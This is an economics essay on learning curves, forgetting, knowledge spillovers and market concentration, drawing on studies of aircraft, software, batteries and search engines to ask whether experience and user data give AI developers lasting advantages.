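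Bongers suggests that mixing the three versions slowed learning, so a design meant to save money on development may add to the cost of production. McDonnell Douglas's experience provides some support, since building the MD-80 on the same line as the older DC-9 sharply raised the DC-9's cost. But the F-35A estimate rests on nine annual budgets, and when Bongers adds a time trend, the learning rate drops to about 4% and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Bongers also measures experience by counting only F-35As, which leaves out whatever Lockheed learned from building the other two versions. Benkard's estimate of 0.70 is much better evidence on carry-over.

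Bongers also estimates forgetting and concludes that within a year it is complete for the F-22A and F-35A and over 90% for the Super Hornet. I don't think these figures are very reliable. For the F-22A, the estimated share of experience that survives a year is 2.5, with a standard error of 5.5, so the data are compatible with losing everything or losing nothing. The Super Hornet estimate of 7% is more precise. But if 93% of experience disappears within a year, "experience" is nearly the same as this year's output, and forgetting is hard to distinguish from economies of scale. Bongers's alternative model for the Super Hornet, which treats experience as permanent and adds an effect of annual order size, fits slightly better.

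### What a five-year head start is worth

Suppose a leader makes 100 units a year for five years before a follower starts making 100 a year too. No knowledge spills over between them, and the learning rate is 20%. The table shows each firm's experience five years after the follower starts, for three rates of retention: no forgetting, which Thompson considers possible, an intermediate case, and Benkard's estimate.

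| Share of experience kept each year | Leader's head start | Leader, if it stopped production | Leader, if it continued | Follower | Cost advantage of a leader that continued |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 20% |
| 90% | 410 | 242 | 651 | 410 | 14% |
| 61% | 235 | 20 | 255 | 235 | 3% |

If the leader stops producing but keeps all its experience, the follower needs the full five years to catch up. At 90% retention, the follower overtakes the leader in the fourth year, and at 61%, in the second. If the leader restarted after five idle years at 61% retention, its costs would be more than twice the follower's.

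Continuing production doesn't preserve the head start either. At 61% retention, the leader's first five years of output are worth only 20 units of experience after another five years, whether or not it stayed in business. The other 235 come from what it has made since, and the follower has made just as much. (With Benkard's steeper learning rate, the remaining cost advantage would be about 5% instead of 3%.)

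This assumes that both firms make the same amount from then on. If the leader uses its lower cost to win twice the follower's sales, its experience tends toward twice the follower's, and its costs stay about 20% lower at any constant rate of forgetting. Forgetting reduces the advantage of having started first, but not that of producing more now. Benkard calculates that building a single version of the plane at 40 a year instead of 20 would have cut Lockheed's labor per plane by 13%, for the same total number of planes. If experience were permanent, the production rate would have made no difference. For related reasons, Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, in *Learning by doing, organizational forgetting, and industry dynamics*, find that forgetting does not simply cancel out learning when firms compete.

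### Which changes would destroy experience in AI?

None of these studies measured forgetting at an AI developer, so what follows is inference from aircraft, ships and ambulances.

Replacing a model every few months probably leaves most experience intact. The old model's parameters and the work of making it cheap to run lose much of their value. Logs of user behavior, test suites, the software that manages training jobs and knowledge of which hardware faults recur should mostly survive. But even small losses can add up when models are replaced often. If 90% of experience carries over each time and a developer replaces its model twice a year, 81% is left after a year. If only 70% carried over, as with the TriStar, 49% would be left, a faster loss than Benkard's rate of forgetting.

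A change of training method should make more of a developer's experience obsolete. Knowing which data mixtures and settings work best under one method may be of little use under another, and the leader has more of this knowledge to lose than a follower. Such a change may be a good time for newcomers to enter, as some did between generations of memory chips. User logs and skill in running large clusters would still be useful, unless the new method needs a different kind of data or hardware. Aircraft executives told Benkard that they avoided changing their processes, even to improve them, because changes disrupted workers' routines. An AI developer that avoided changing its methods would probably fall behind for other reasons.

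When staff leave, a company loses whatever they knew that it had not recorded. An AI developer keeps its code and its records of past experiments, including failures, so it should lose less than Lockheed did when a skilled assembler left. The main loss is likely to be judgment about which experiments are worth running, which is hard to write down. Moving people between teams could have a similar effect, as it did under Lockheed's seniority rules. If a researcher leaves the leading developer for a competitor, the competitor may also gain the knowledge that the leader loses.

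Fast growth would make this matter less. If a developer's output doubles every year, the latest year accounts for half of everything it has produced. A follower that matched the leader's output for that year alone would have half its experience, even with no forgetting. At a 20% learning rate, the leader's costs would be 20% lower than the follower's. With the TriStar's rate of forgetting, they would be 11% lower.

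## Who keeps the benefit of experience in software: the firm, its staff or everyone?

A chipmaker's experience lowers the cost of the next chip. In software, another copy already costs almost nothing, so experience instead affects how quickly programmers write the next version and how well it works. AI models are similar, since they are expensive to train but cheap to copy. A software company's knowledge is partly in its code and partly in its programmers' heads, but a lot of code is public. *Crowdsourced Digital Goods and Firm Productivity* (Nagle, 2016) cites a 2014 industry estimate that more than half of firms use or contribute to open-source software, which anyone may read, change and share, usually for free. AI developers also build on public code, and some publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

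This makes software a closer comparison for AI than aircraft or memory chips, but an imperfect one, because an AI developer needs chips and electricity for every answer its model gives. Learning to provide those answers cheaply is more like learning in a factory.

### What a team learns about its own code

Programmers get faster with experience, but mostly at working on code they know. Boh, Slaughter and Espinosa (2007), in *Learning from Experience in Software Development*, used more than 14 years of records from a telecommunications company, going back to the start of work on one of its major products. They measured productivity on requests to change part of the product. For requests that one developer completed alone, experience with the same system helped most. For groups and larger organizational units, varied experience with related systems mattered more. Experience with unrelated systems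 helped least at all three levels.

This suggests that when a programmer leaves for a competitor, the old employer loses more than the new one gains, because much of what made that person productive was knowledge of a system the competitor doesn't have. A group's knowledge of how related systems fit together, like what Boeing's wartime plant had learned, is probably even harder to take to another firm.

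In *Congestion in Onboarding Workers and Sticky R&D*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York report, Bloesch and Weber (2023) measured how long newcomers take to acquire this kind of knowledge. Their data cover 36,537 open-source projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and review each other's changes. They measured productivity by the time between proposing a change and getting it approved. Because many people work on several projects, they could separate experience on one project from general programming experience. They compared each person's productivity with that person's own productivity earlier on the same project.

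Approval times fell over a newcomer's first six months on a project and then leveled off. Reviewers also made fewer comments. The estimated times all lie between about six and eight days, so the improvement is a quarter at most. This may understate how much people learn, because experienced developers take on harder changes, which take longer to approve. But some of the faster approval probably reflects reviewers' trust rather than developers' skill.

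Bloesch and Weber's result concerns what a replacement has to learn, not what a project loses when someone leaves. They rely on earlier research for the idea that departing staff take knowledge with them. But their result implies that a company replacing an experienced developer with an equally talented outsider should expect several months of slower work.

Hiring many people at once makes the problem somewhat worse. Bloesch and Weber counted newcomers as established once they had stayed six months or begun reviewing other people's code. About 47% of newcomers became established when there were very few of them relative to experienced members, and about 40% did when the two groups were equal in size. A project with 100 experienced members would therefore gain about 46 established developers from 100 recruits who arrived ten at a time, and about 40 if they all came together. Bloesch and Weber's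 explanation is that experienced members have limited time to review newcomers' work. This would slow down a follower that tried to catch up by hiring, but not by very much. (Most people on these projects were volunteers, so a company would presumably keep a larger share of its recruits.)

Inside a company, some of this teaching depends on being in the same room. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2025), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied software engineers at a Fortune 500 company before and after its offices closed in 2020, and again when staff had to return. Sitting near teammates increased the feedback engineers received on their code by 18.3% and improved the code's quality, with the largest gains among newer and younger employees. Competitors who can only read the finished code don't receive this feedback.

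### What programmers take with them

Workers take some knowledge with them when they change jobs. In *Job Hopping, Knowledge Spillovers, and Regional Returns to Information Technology Investments*, Tambe and Hitt (2010) matched the job histories of several hundred thousand American IT workers, taken from a recruitment website, to financial data on publicly listed companies. According to Brookings, a research organization, the records behind their later work cover as much as a sixth of the US IT workforce.

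Tambe and Hitt measured a company's IT investment by the number of IT workers it employed, and its IT intensity by their share of its staff. For each company, they added up the IT intensity of every firm that supplied at least 5% of its IT recruits. They tested whether companies that hired from IT-intensive firms produced more than others with the same capital, labor and IT staff.

Across 36,300 observations over two decades, a company's return from other firms' IT investment was about 20% of the return on its own. *Job Hopping, Information Technology Spillovers, and Productivity Growth*, a later paper by the same researchers, estimates that knowledge brought by new hires contributed 20–30% as much to productivity growth as companies' own IT investment.

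Successful companies might attract people from other successful companies, so Tambe and Hitt ran several checks. Hiring from highly productive firms made no detectable difference after they accounted for those firms' IT intensity. Recruiting non-IT staff, such as managers and salespeople, from IT-intensive firms also made no detectable difference. Controlling for the recruits' education and experience barely changed the result. These checks make it fairly likely that the recruits brought know-how with them.

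Tambe and Hitt followed companies over time and found that a company's productivity was slightly lower when others in its industry invested more in IT, which they attribute to competition. A rival's progress can therefore hurt a company that does not hire from it.

The variety of firms that recruits come from may also matter. *Are All Spillovers Created Equal?*, which also uses job histories, finds that companies can become substantially more productive by hiring IT workers from a structurally diverse network of firms, but finds little benefit from hiring other staff this way. If that applies to AI, a company behind the leader may learn more by recruiting from many firms than by recruiting only from the leader.

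Programmers might also learn from others nearby without anyone changing jobs. Abou El-Komboz and Fackler (2023), in *Productivity Spillovers among Knowledge Workers in Agglomerations*, tested this using the number of changes that 21,116 GitHub users in the United States and Canada made to public code between 2015 and 2021. They measured the size of a user's local cluster as the share of all users of the same group of programming languages who lived in that user's city. A 10% larger cluster was associated with 2.8% more changes. The effect came from work on other people's projects, and was not distinguishable from zero for users' own projects.

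The 2.8% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 0.3% to 5.2%. When Abou El-Komboz and Fackler looked at changes from one period to the next, the effect was close to zero. It rose to 2.0% when they predicted each cluster's growth from activity in other cities, to remove local causes that could affect both cluster size and output. They also could not see work on private code, which is most of what a software company would want to protect.

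Employers may explain part of the effect. Using patents, Jin, Kermani and colleagues (2026) found that a 10% increase in the number of inventors at a firm raised each inventor's citation-weighted output by 2.2%. The effect of the surrounding city largely disappeared once they controlled for the makeup of firms and where they chose to locate. Abou El-Komboz and Fackler did not control for employers, so their figure may include learning from colleagues at the same company. Tambe and Hitt found that IT investment by nearby firms had no detectable benefit for a company that hired few people from them, which is also evidence against a large effect of location alone. A rival probably gains little from being near a leader's programmers until it hires some of them, and AI developers do hire each other's staff.

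### Free code, unequal benefits

Not every company benefits from public code, even though it should be the easiest knowledge to share because a company can download it without hiring anyone. Nagle (2019), in *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity*, found that a 1% increase in the use of free open-source software raised productivity by 0.002–0.008% in firms with complementary capabilities, but found no such effect in other firms.

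In *Capturing Value From Free Digital Goods*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Nagle summarizes the research, which covers more than 1,500 US companies from 2000 to 2009 in industries such as manufacturing, technology and retail. Heavy users of IT and companies in IT-producing industries became more productive right away, probably because they already had the technical staff and infrastructure. Other companies saw no gain in the year they adopted the software and only small gains later.

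The percentages look small partly because they describe the effect of using only 1% more free software. If the same relationship held for larger changes, doubling the use of free software would raise productivity by about 0.1–0.6%. For a company with $2 billion a year in value added (sales minus the cost of materials), that would be worth roughly $3 million to $11 million. The effect was smaller in larger firms. Free code therefore seems to help small companies with the skills to use it catch up with large ones, while companies without those skills fall further behind.

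Working on public code also seems to make a company better at using it. Some companies pay their programmers to improve open-source software even though competitors can use the result for free. Nagle (2018), in *Learning by Contributing*, found that such companies got up to 100% more productive value from using open-source software than companies that used it without contributing. The figure does not measure a company's total output.

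For this comparison, Nagle combined data on the technology companies used with records of who had contributed code to Linux, a free operating system. The benefit came mainly from writing code, not from approving others' code. MIT Sloan Management Review suggests that people who approve code are usually senior and have less to learn, whereas those who write it get feedback from more experienced users. Companies that are already good at software may also be more likely to contribute. Nagle compared similar companies and tracked them over time, which reduces this bias but can't eliminate it.

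In 1990, the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called this idea absorptive capacity, meaning a firm's ability to recognize, take in and use outside knowledge. They argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. Tambe and Hitt found a similar pattern in the knowledge that new hires bring. The benefit of hiring from IT-intensive firms grew with the hiring company's own IT investment. Their estimates imply no detectable benefit for a company with almost no IT staff, so a company can't simply wait for others to do the learning and then hire a few of their people.

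None of these software studies yields a spillover coefficient comparable to the ones for chips. Tambe and Hitt's 20% is similar in size to the chip estimates of 0.14 and about 0.3, but it compares returns on IT investment, not learning from units of output, and many of the companies that hire from one another are not competitors. Boh and colleagues studied a single company, and the GitHub studies did not track knowledge moving between firms. To estimate the coefficient for software, economists would need to measure experience, and either cost or quality, at each of several competing firms.

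Absorptive capacity also raises a problem for the chip model, which gives every firm the same coefficient, s. In the earlier example, where s was 0.3, the leader's costs were 13% below the follower's and 19% below the newcomer's. Suppose, for illustration, that firms with less experience absorb less, so that s is 0.3 for the leader, 0.2 for the follower and 0.1 for the newcomer. The leader's costs are then 21% below the follower's and 43% below the newcomer's. Most of the extra disadvantage falls on the newcomer, which depends entirely on other firms' knowledge.

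For AI, this suggests that published research, public code and open-weight models help experienced followers more than newcomers. But the evidence is indirect. Nagle's data on companies' use of open-source software end in 2009, and many of the companies were software users rather than developers. AI coding agents may since have reduced the advantage of experience, because a newcomer can now buy some of the expertise that companies once had to build themselves.

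## When does a learning advantage end in dominance by one firm?

An experienced firm's lower costs make it dominant only if it wins enough later sales to stay ahead. In economists' models of this contest, which date back to the early 1980s, one firm takes over most easily when learning is steep, buyers see little difference between the products and a follower that cannot win sales gives up. Two firms survive when learning rates are more typical and products differ somewhat.

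### Why a firm may sell below cost

A unit's dynamic marginal cost is its current production cost minus the value of the future savings from producing it. Irwin and Klenow used the same measure for memory chips.

Suppose the first unit of a product costs $100 and the learning rate is 20%. The 64th unit then costs $26.21 and the 1,024th costs $10.74. A firm making its 64th unit plans to stop at 1,024. If it makes one extra unit now and keeps its later plans unchanged, it will make 1,025 units, and its total spending will rise only by the cost of the 1,025th, about $10.73. The extra unit costs $26.21 today but saves $15.48 later, so the firm could sell it for $15 and still increase its total profit.

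Michael Spence showed in *The Learning Curve and Competition* (1981) that a firm that doesn't discount the future should treat its final cost as its true cost from the first day. The case for low prices is weaker if the firm discounts the future or expects to sell less. If it values later savings at half their face value, the dynamic marginal cost of the extra unit is $18.47. If it doesn't discount but plans to stop at 128 units, that cost is about $20.92. So a firm that expects to win most future sales can afford to charge less today than an equally experienced rival that doesn't.

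An AI developer that learns from its users has the same reason to charge them less than it costs to serve them, or to release a model earlier than it otherwise would.

Low prices also affect rivals. In *Learning-by-Doing and Market Performance* (1983), Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole modeled firms that consider how their output today will change their competitors' behavior tomorrow. Deng, Jia and colleagues point out in *Dynamic Seller Competition When Buyers Have Bargaining Power* (2026) that the firms in those models end up identical. The models therefore help explain output and efficiency, but they can't show whether a lead grows.

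### Who gains more from the next sale?

*The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (Cabral and Riordan, 1994) models two firms that sell slightly different products to one buyer after another. Buyers' tastes vary and the firms can't predict them, so the firm with higher costs still wins some sales.

Suppose the leader is one sale ahead. If it wins the next sale it will be two ahead, and if it loses the firms will be level. What each firm has at stake is then:

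leader's gain = value of being two ahead − value of being level

follower's gain = value of being level − value of being two behind

If a firm is worth $10 million when two ahead, $4 million when level and $1 million when two behind, the leader stands to gain $6 million and the follower $3 million, so the leader will cut its price further. If the values are $7 million, $4 million and zero, the follower has more to gain. In general, the leader has more to gain when the firms' combined value is higher with one firm two ahead than with both level. This is often true because evenly matched firms compete away each other's profits. The example is simplified, since a firm's value also depends on how much it still has to learn. The leader also has lower current costs, so it may be more likely to win even when the follower has more to gain.

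Cabral and Riordan proved that if firms care either very little or very much about the future, the leader is more likely to win the next sale, and its chances improve as its lead grows. When firms care very little, only current costs matter, and the leader's are lower. Between the two extremes, Cabral and Riordan constructed examples in which costs stop falling after two sales and the leader is not more likely to win. A leader that has already reached the lowest cost gains no further savings from another sale, while the follower can still lower its costs.

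A leader that is always more likely to win the next sale doesn't necessarily dominate forever. If costs stop falling after enough experience, a follower that wins occasional sales eventually reaches the same costs as the leader. The lead lasts only if the follower quits, forgets what it has learned, or faces a learning curve that never flattens.

### When the follower can quit

Cabral and Riordan showed by example that one firm can end up alone if firms are able to leave the market. Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2014) found that this can happen under a wide range of conditions. Sweeting, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Price Competition, Learning-by-Doing, and Strategic Buyers*, reproduced their main example. A firm's first unit costs $10 (the dollar signs are only for convenience), the learning rate is 25%, and cost stops falling at $3.25, after 14 sales. With these numbers, the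 model has three equilibria, meaning sets of strategies in which neither firm can do better by changing its own:

| | Price war | Mild price war | Coexistence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening price | −$34.78 | $3.27 | $5.05 |
| Chance per period that a follower with no sales quits, once the leader has made nine | 22% | 4% | 0% |
| Long-run chance of monopoly | about 92% | about 15% | 0% |
| Average long-run price | $8.26 | $5.74 | $5.24 |

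In the price war, each firm would pay a buyer $34.78 to take its first unit. Real firms don't do this, but the figure reflects how much a monopoly is worth in the model. The first sale matters because a firm that has made one never leaves the market. If both firms expect the loser of the first sale to leave, each will compete hard for that sale. The winner then keeps its price so low that the loser has little reason to stay, which confirms the expectation. If neither expects the other to leave, winning the first sale is worth much less and both survive. Costs, learning and buyers' tastes are the same in all three columns, so knowing the learning rate isn't enough to predict who survives.

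Besanko and colleagues distinguish between cutting prices to gain an advantage and cutting them to deny the rival one. The second motive is especially important in producing monopoly. During the price war, a leader with one sale charges $0.08 for a unit that costs it $7.50. Once the follower has left the market, the leader charges more than $8.50.

This looks like predatory pricing, the practice of selling at a loss to drive out a competitor and then raising prices. Cabral and Riordan (1997), in *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare*, accept that rational firms can do this, but show that a price below cost is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of predation. In the coexistence column, for example, both firms open at $5.05 with a current cost of $10, and neither leaves. Cabral and Riordan also find that banning predation could help or harm consumers, depending on the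 market.

The learning rate affects whether monopoly is possible. When Sweeting and colleagues varied the learning rate alone, they found only lasting competition at rates below about 20%. A 1985 review they cite put the average of 97 published estimates at 15%. The memory-chip estimate of 20% is right at the threshold they found.

That boundary depends on how similar the products are. In the main example, a firm that charges $1 less than its rival wins about 73% of the sales. If buyers' tastes vary slightly more than in that example, two firms survive at a 25% learning rate even when buyers are short-sighted. If buyers hardly distinguish between the products, monopoly can occur at learning rates only a little above 10%.

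### Buyers who want a second supplier

The price war depends on buyers taking the lowest price without considering what they will pay later. A company that buys the same product every year has a reason to consider later prices. In Sweeting and colleagues' example, future purchases are worth $114.57 to buyers as a group if there are two established sellers, and $34.99 if there is one. A buyer who expects to receive a tenth of the difference would gain about $8 from keeping the second seller in business.

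When the leader in the price war has made two sales and the follower none, the leader charges $0.56 and the follower $4.15. At these prices, short-sighted buyers choose the follower 2.7% of the time, while buyers who each expect a tenth of the future benefit choose it 30.6% of the time. This makes the follower more likely to stay in the market and gives the leader less reason to try to drive it out. Both monopoly-prone equilibria disappear once each buyer expects slightly more than 14% of the future benefit, which is roughly the case in a market of seven equal buyers.

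The threshold of seven buyers changes with the model's assumptions. When Sweeting and colleagues made the products more alike, ruling out monopoly required each buyer to expect half of the future benefit, as in a market of two buyers. When they mixed four large buyers with many small ones, monopoly remained possible until the large buyers made about 79% of purchases. The model also leaves out long contracts, which a leader might use to protect its largest customers from later price increases. Preserving competition doesn't always benefit buyers, because a price war gives the earliest ones very low prices.

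Hard bargaining has a different effect from looking ahead. Deng and colleagues let buyers negotiate prices in a similar model, where firms can lose know-how but cannot leave the market, and found that moderate bargaining power often increases concentration. The low-cost leader has a larger margin than the follower, so a buyer who bargains hard gets a larger discount from the leader, making its price even more attractive by comparison. The leader also expects its lead to last longer, so it has more to gain from winning the current sale.

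The way large customers use their buying power may therefore matter for AI. A company can help keep a second developer in business by giving it some work, but may help the leader if it only demands a discount from every developer. Someone choosing a chatbot for personal use buys too little to have either effect.

### How forgetting can protect the leader

Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues (2010) studied firms that can't leave but can forget. In their model, a firm with know-how e loses one unit of it in a given period with probability

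1 − (1 − δ)^e

where δ sets the rate of forgetting. A firm with more know-how is more likely to lose some, so forgetting might seem to help the follower. It can instead keep the follower from ever catching up.

Suppose δ is 3% and costs are as in the table above. A firm with 15 units of know-how, where cost reaches its minimum, has a 37% chance of losing one each period, so it must win 37% of sales to stay there. A follower that wins 20% of sales stops progressing at about 7 units, where its cost is $4.46. The leader wins the other 80%, which is more than enough to stay at $3.25, so the follower's cost remains 37% higher as long as the shares stay the same. Without forgetting, the same follower would reach the minimum after 14 sales, or about 70 periods, and the leader's advantage would be gone.

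Forgetting also gives the leader more reason to deny its rival a sale, because a follower that loses the sale may lose know-how instead of keeping what it has. But the leader can forget too, and may lose its position after losing several sales in a row. If forgetting is very fast, neither firm gets far enough ahead to have a lead worth protecting. As in the model with exit, the same costs can lead to different levels of concentration, depending on what the firms expect of each other. According to Sweeting and colleagues, buyers who look ahead usually make the more concentrated outcomes less likely here as well.

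### Where the cost gap settles

Now suppose that nobody leaves, nobody forgets and the learning curve never flattens. If the leader makes a constant share σ of all sales, each unit that the industry sells adds σ + s(1 − σ) to the leader's experience on average and (1 − σ) + sσ to the follower's. Over time, whatever experience the firms had at the start becomes negligible, and the ratio settles at

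leader's experience / follower's experience = (σ + s(1 − σ)) / ((1 − σ) + sσ)

With 80% of sales and no spillovers, the leader ends up with 4 times the follower's experience. If s is 0.3, as in memory chips, the ratio is 1.95. The table gives the leader's cost advantage at a learning rate of 20%:

| Leader's share of sales | s = 0 | s = 0.14 | s = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 12% | 9% | 7% |
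| 80% | 36% | 27% | 19% |
| 95% | 61% | 41% | 29% |

Spillovers also limit the leader's advantage. Even a leader that makes every sale can have at most 1/s times the experience of a rival that makes none. This caps its cost advantage at 32% when s = 0.3 and 47% when s = 0.14, while without spillovers there is no cap.

The formula takes the leader's share as given, but the share depends partly on the cost gap. Suppose both firms add the same percentage to their costs when they set prices. Let k be the percentage by which the leader's sales rise, relative to the follower's, when its relative price falls by 1%. If the leader has 1% more experience, its cost is about b% lower and its sales are about b × k% higher. With no spillovers, the gap in experience widens if b × k is more than 1. With spillovers, a small lead grows only if

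b × k × (1 − s) / (1 + s) > 1

At a 20% learning rate, b is 0.32, so k has to exceed 3.1 with no spillovers and 5.8 at s = 0.3. If k is 6 and nothing leaks, the leader eventually takes almost the whole market. If k is 6 and s is 0.3, its share settles at about 70%. If k is 5 and s is 0.3, the lead disappears. Fairly small differences in how buyers respond to price can therefore decide whether a market ends up with one firm or two equal ones. (A real leader might keep part of its cost advantage as profit instead of cutting its price, and its share would then grow more slowly.)

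For AI, k probably varies a lot between customers. A business whose software can send the same request to several developers' models can switch for a small saving, but a person who is used to one assistant, or has stored years of work in it, may not switch even for a large one. Customers who are reluctant to switch protect whichever developer they chose first, which could be the follower.

A new technology can end the process at any point. If experience with the old product doesn't carry over, a leader with 80% of sales starts the next product even with its rival. To stay dominant, it would have to drive the rival out before the change or have some other advantage, such as money or customers. A flattening learning curve has a slower effect. The leader may keep its fourfold advantage in experience, but that stops mattering once extra experience no longer lowers cost.

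### Wide-bodied aircraft

The airliner industry of the 1970s met most of the conditions for a price war. Lockheed's TriStar and the DC-10 were close substitutes, and Benkard estimated the TriStar's learning rate at 36%, far above the 20% boundary.

*A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft* (Benkard, 2004) models the whole market, with manufacturers choosing how many planes to make in light of the effect on their future costs. The model can account for two unusual features of the industry, its small number of producers and its long periods of pricing planes below production cost.

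Forgetting limits how long it makes sense for a firm to sell at a loss to gain experience. At the rate Benkard estimated for the TriStar, only 23% of the experience gained from building one extra plane is left after three years. Lockheed could justify selling a plane at a loss if many orders were about to follow, but not if they were several years away. When Lockheed stopped making the TriStar, no monopoly followed, because Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Airbus still sold wide-bodied planes, which differed in size and range.

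Airlines in Benkard's model consider only the plane they are buying now. Real airlines order repeatedly, and large ones negotiate their prices. An airline that expects to need planes for decades has good reason to keep a second manufacturer in business. The model leaves out this motive, so it probably overstates the risk of monopoly.

### Electric-vehicle batteries

Batteries are a better test of moderate learning. Engineers have to adjust hundreds of settings to make them, and tiny impurities can ruin a cell. The battery factory that Tesla and Panasonic opened in Nevada in 2017 at first scrapped 80–90% of its output, and took years to get this down to 15%.

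Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Down the Cost*, estimated the learning rate using electric-vehicle sales in 13 countries between 2013 and 2020. Battery makers keep their costs secret, so the economists inferred them from vehicle prices, after estimating the profit margins of carmakers and battery suppliers. An efficient supplier also sells more and therefore gains more experience. To account for this reverse causation, the economists used differences in government subsidies, which raised some suppliers' sales more than others' for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

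Battery suppliers' estimated learning rate is 9.2%, after allowing for economies of scale, input prices and industry-wide technical progress. *It's Not Just Subsidies*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research center, attributes 42% of the fall in battery costs to suppliers' own production experience and 34% to industry-wide technical progress, which lowers costs for followers as well as leaders.

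A learning rate of 9.2% should not produce a monopoly by itself unless buyers see almost no difference between batteries. If there were no spillovers, a leader with 80% of sales would have costs only 18% below the follower's. Its lead would grow only if k were above 7.

Yet Chinese battery suppliers gained ground on more efficient Japanese and Korean ones. From 2016 to 2019, China's government subsidized electric vehicles only if their batteries came from approved domestic suppliers. The two largest, CATL and BYD, gained sales they might otherwise have lost, and their costs then fell faster than those of their foreign rivals. Outside China, the share of electric-vehicle models with Chinese batteries rose from nearly zero in 2016 to 4% in 2019 and 11% in 2020. Experience comes from sales, so a government that controls access to a large market can help a follower catch up with firms that have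 lower costs.

SCCEI estimates that the rule cost the European Union, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Canada a combined $7.64 billion. Chinese consumers paid more for their cars, and Chinese carmakers lost money at first but later gained from cheaper batteries. Barwick and colleagues estimate that if China had introduced the rule five years later, in 2021, its consumers would have lost more than its battery makers gained.

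Timing mattered because each doubling of experience takes more output than the last. At a 9.2% learning rate, making another million batteries cuts costs by 9.2% for a supplier that has made one million, but by only about 0.4% for one that has made 32 million. Protection therefore produces much less learning in a mature industry, while consumers still lose access to the cheaper foreign product.

Battery makers also keep little of the benefit of their learning. In the January 2025 version of the study, CATL receives 22% of the total benefit from its additional experience, and carmakers, car buyers and other firms get the rest. When CATL sets its price, it has reason to count only the savings it keeps. Its dynamic marginal cost is therefore higher than if it kept the whole benefit, and it has less reason to sell at a loss to get ahead.

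The estimates leave out some of the strategic behavior in Cabral and Riordan's theory. Deng and colleagues note that the battery study assumes firms expect future profit margins to equal current ones, whatever the outcome of the present negotiation. The economists also calculated the effects of alternative policies without re-solving the model for each one. If Panasonic or Samsung had foreseen how much the Chinese rule would strengthen CATL, they might have cut prices elsewhere to deny it sales. The $7.64 billion figure doesn't account for that response.

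## Does having more users make an AI system better, and by enough to keep rivals out?

An AI developer may gain experience by having users, much as battery makers gain it by selling batteries. This happens through a loop known as the data flywheel, in which more users yield more data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. The loop is weak if any one of its four links is weak: use has to produce informative data, the developer needs permission to train on the data, training has to improve the product, and people have to switch because of the improvement.

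The best measurements come from web search, where more data clearly improves the results but seems to have almost no effect on which search engine people use. AI differs from search in several ways, and a cycle in which more users improve the system and a better system attracts more users looks most plausible in coding.

### Who gets the data, and who may train on it?

A search engine gets a fairly clear signal from its users, because a click shows which result looked useful. A chatbot's signal is weaker, since someone who leaves after one answer may be satisfied or may have given up. Coding assistants get a clearer signal than chatbots, because programmers accept or reject their suggestions and the resulting code passes or fails its tests.

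The model's developer doesn't always receive this signal. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool that combines models from several developers. Cursor deals with the programmers, so it is the first to see what they accept. Open-weight models are a more extreme case. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. When people run one of these on their own computers, Alibaba gets no record of how they use it.

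Corporate agreements usually bar AI companies from training on business customers' data, according to Garicano and Saa-Requejo in *Three theses on AI value capture*. In March 2023, OpenAI stopped training by default on data that companies send through its API, which connects their software to its models. Consumers mostly allow training, if only by leaving a default setting unchanged. OpenAI can train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, and Google has a similar arrangement for its Gemini app. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025 so that it could train on chats and coding sessions from personal accounts unless the user declined.

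In 2026 some researchers suspected that unpublished work they had shared with an AI had reached its developer. After OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said the company had taken up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied seeing that work and said Buckmaster's recent prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR. The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre called this "essentially the same finding" as work that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really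 make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. Neither case establishes that anything passed from a user's session into a model, but people who fear this may share less with AI systems.

### What more data did for search engines

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, ran an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. In April 2020 Cliqz answered the same 5,000 searches using 12 different amounts of its past click data, from all of it down to 0.1%, with the same algorithm each time. More than 500 people then rated a sample of the results, along with Google's and Bing's, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

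For common searches, Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's and stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data. For rare searches, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. Each of these rare searches came up about once a week, but together they made up 74% of traffic, so a small search engine has too little data for most of the searches it receives.

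The experiment probably understates what Cliqz would lose with less data, because Cliqz did not retrain its algorithm at each data level. The experiment also can't show whether Cliqz would have matched Google if it had Google's data.

Cliqz had already found a way to learn from its rivals. Its browser software anonymously recorded what people searched for and clicked on, even when they used Google or Bing. This was a spillover like those in chipmaking, except that it came through customers. A follower in AI can similarly train on a leading model's outputs, which is known as distillation. Some followers depend on such help. Lei, Chen and Sen studied a smaller Chinese search engine that received data from the market leader in *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*. Klein and colleagues report that losing access to this data cut the click rate on the smaller firm's search suggestions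 by 4.6%.

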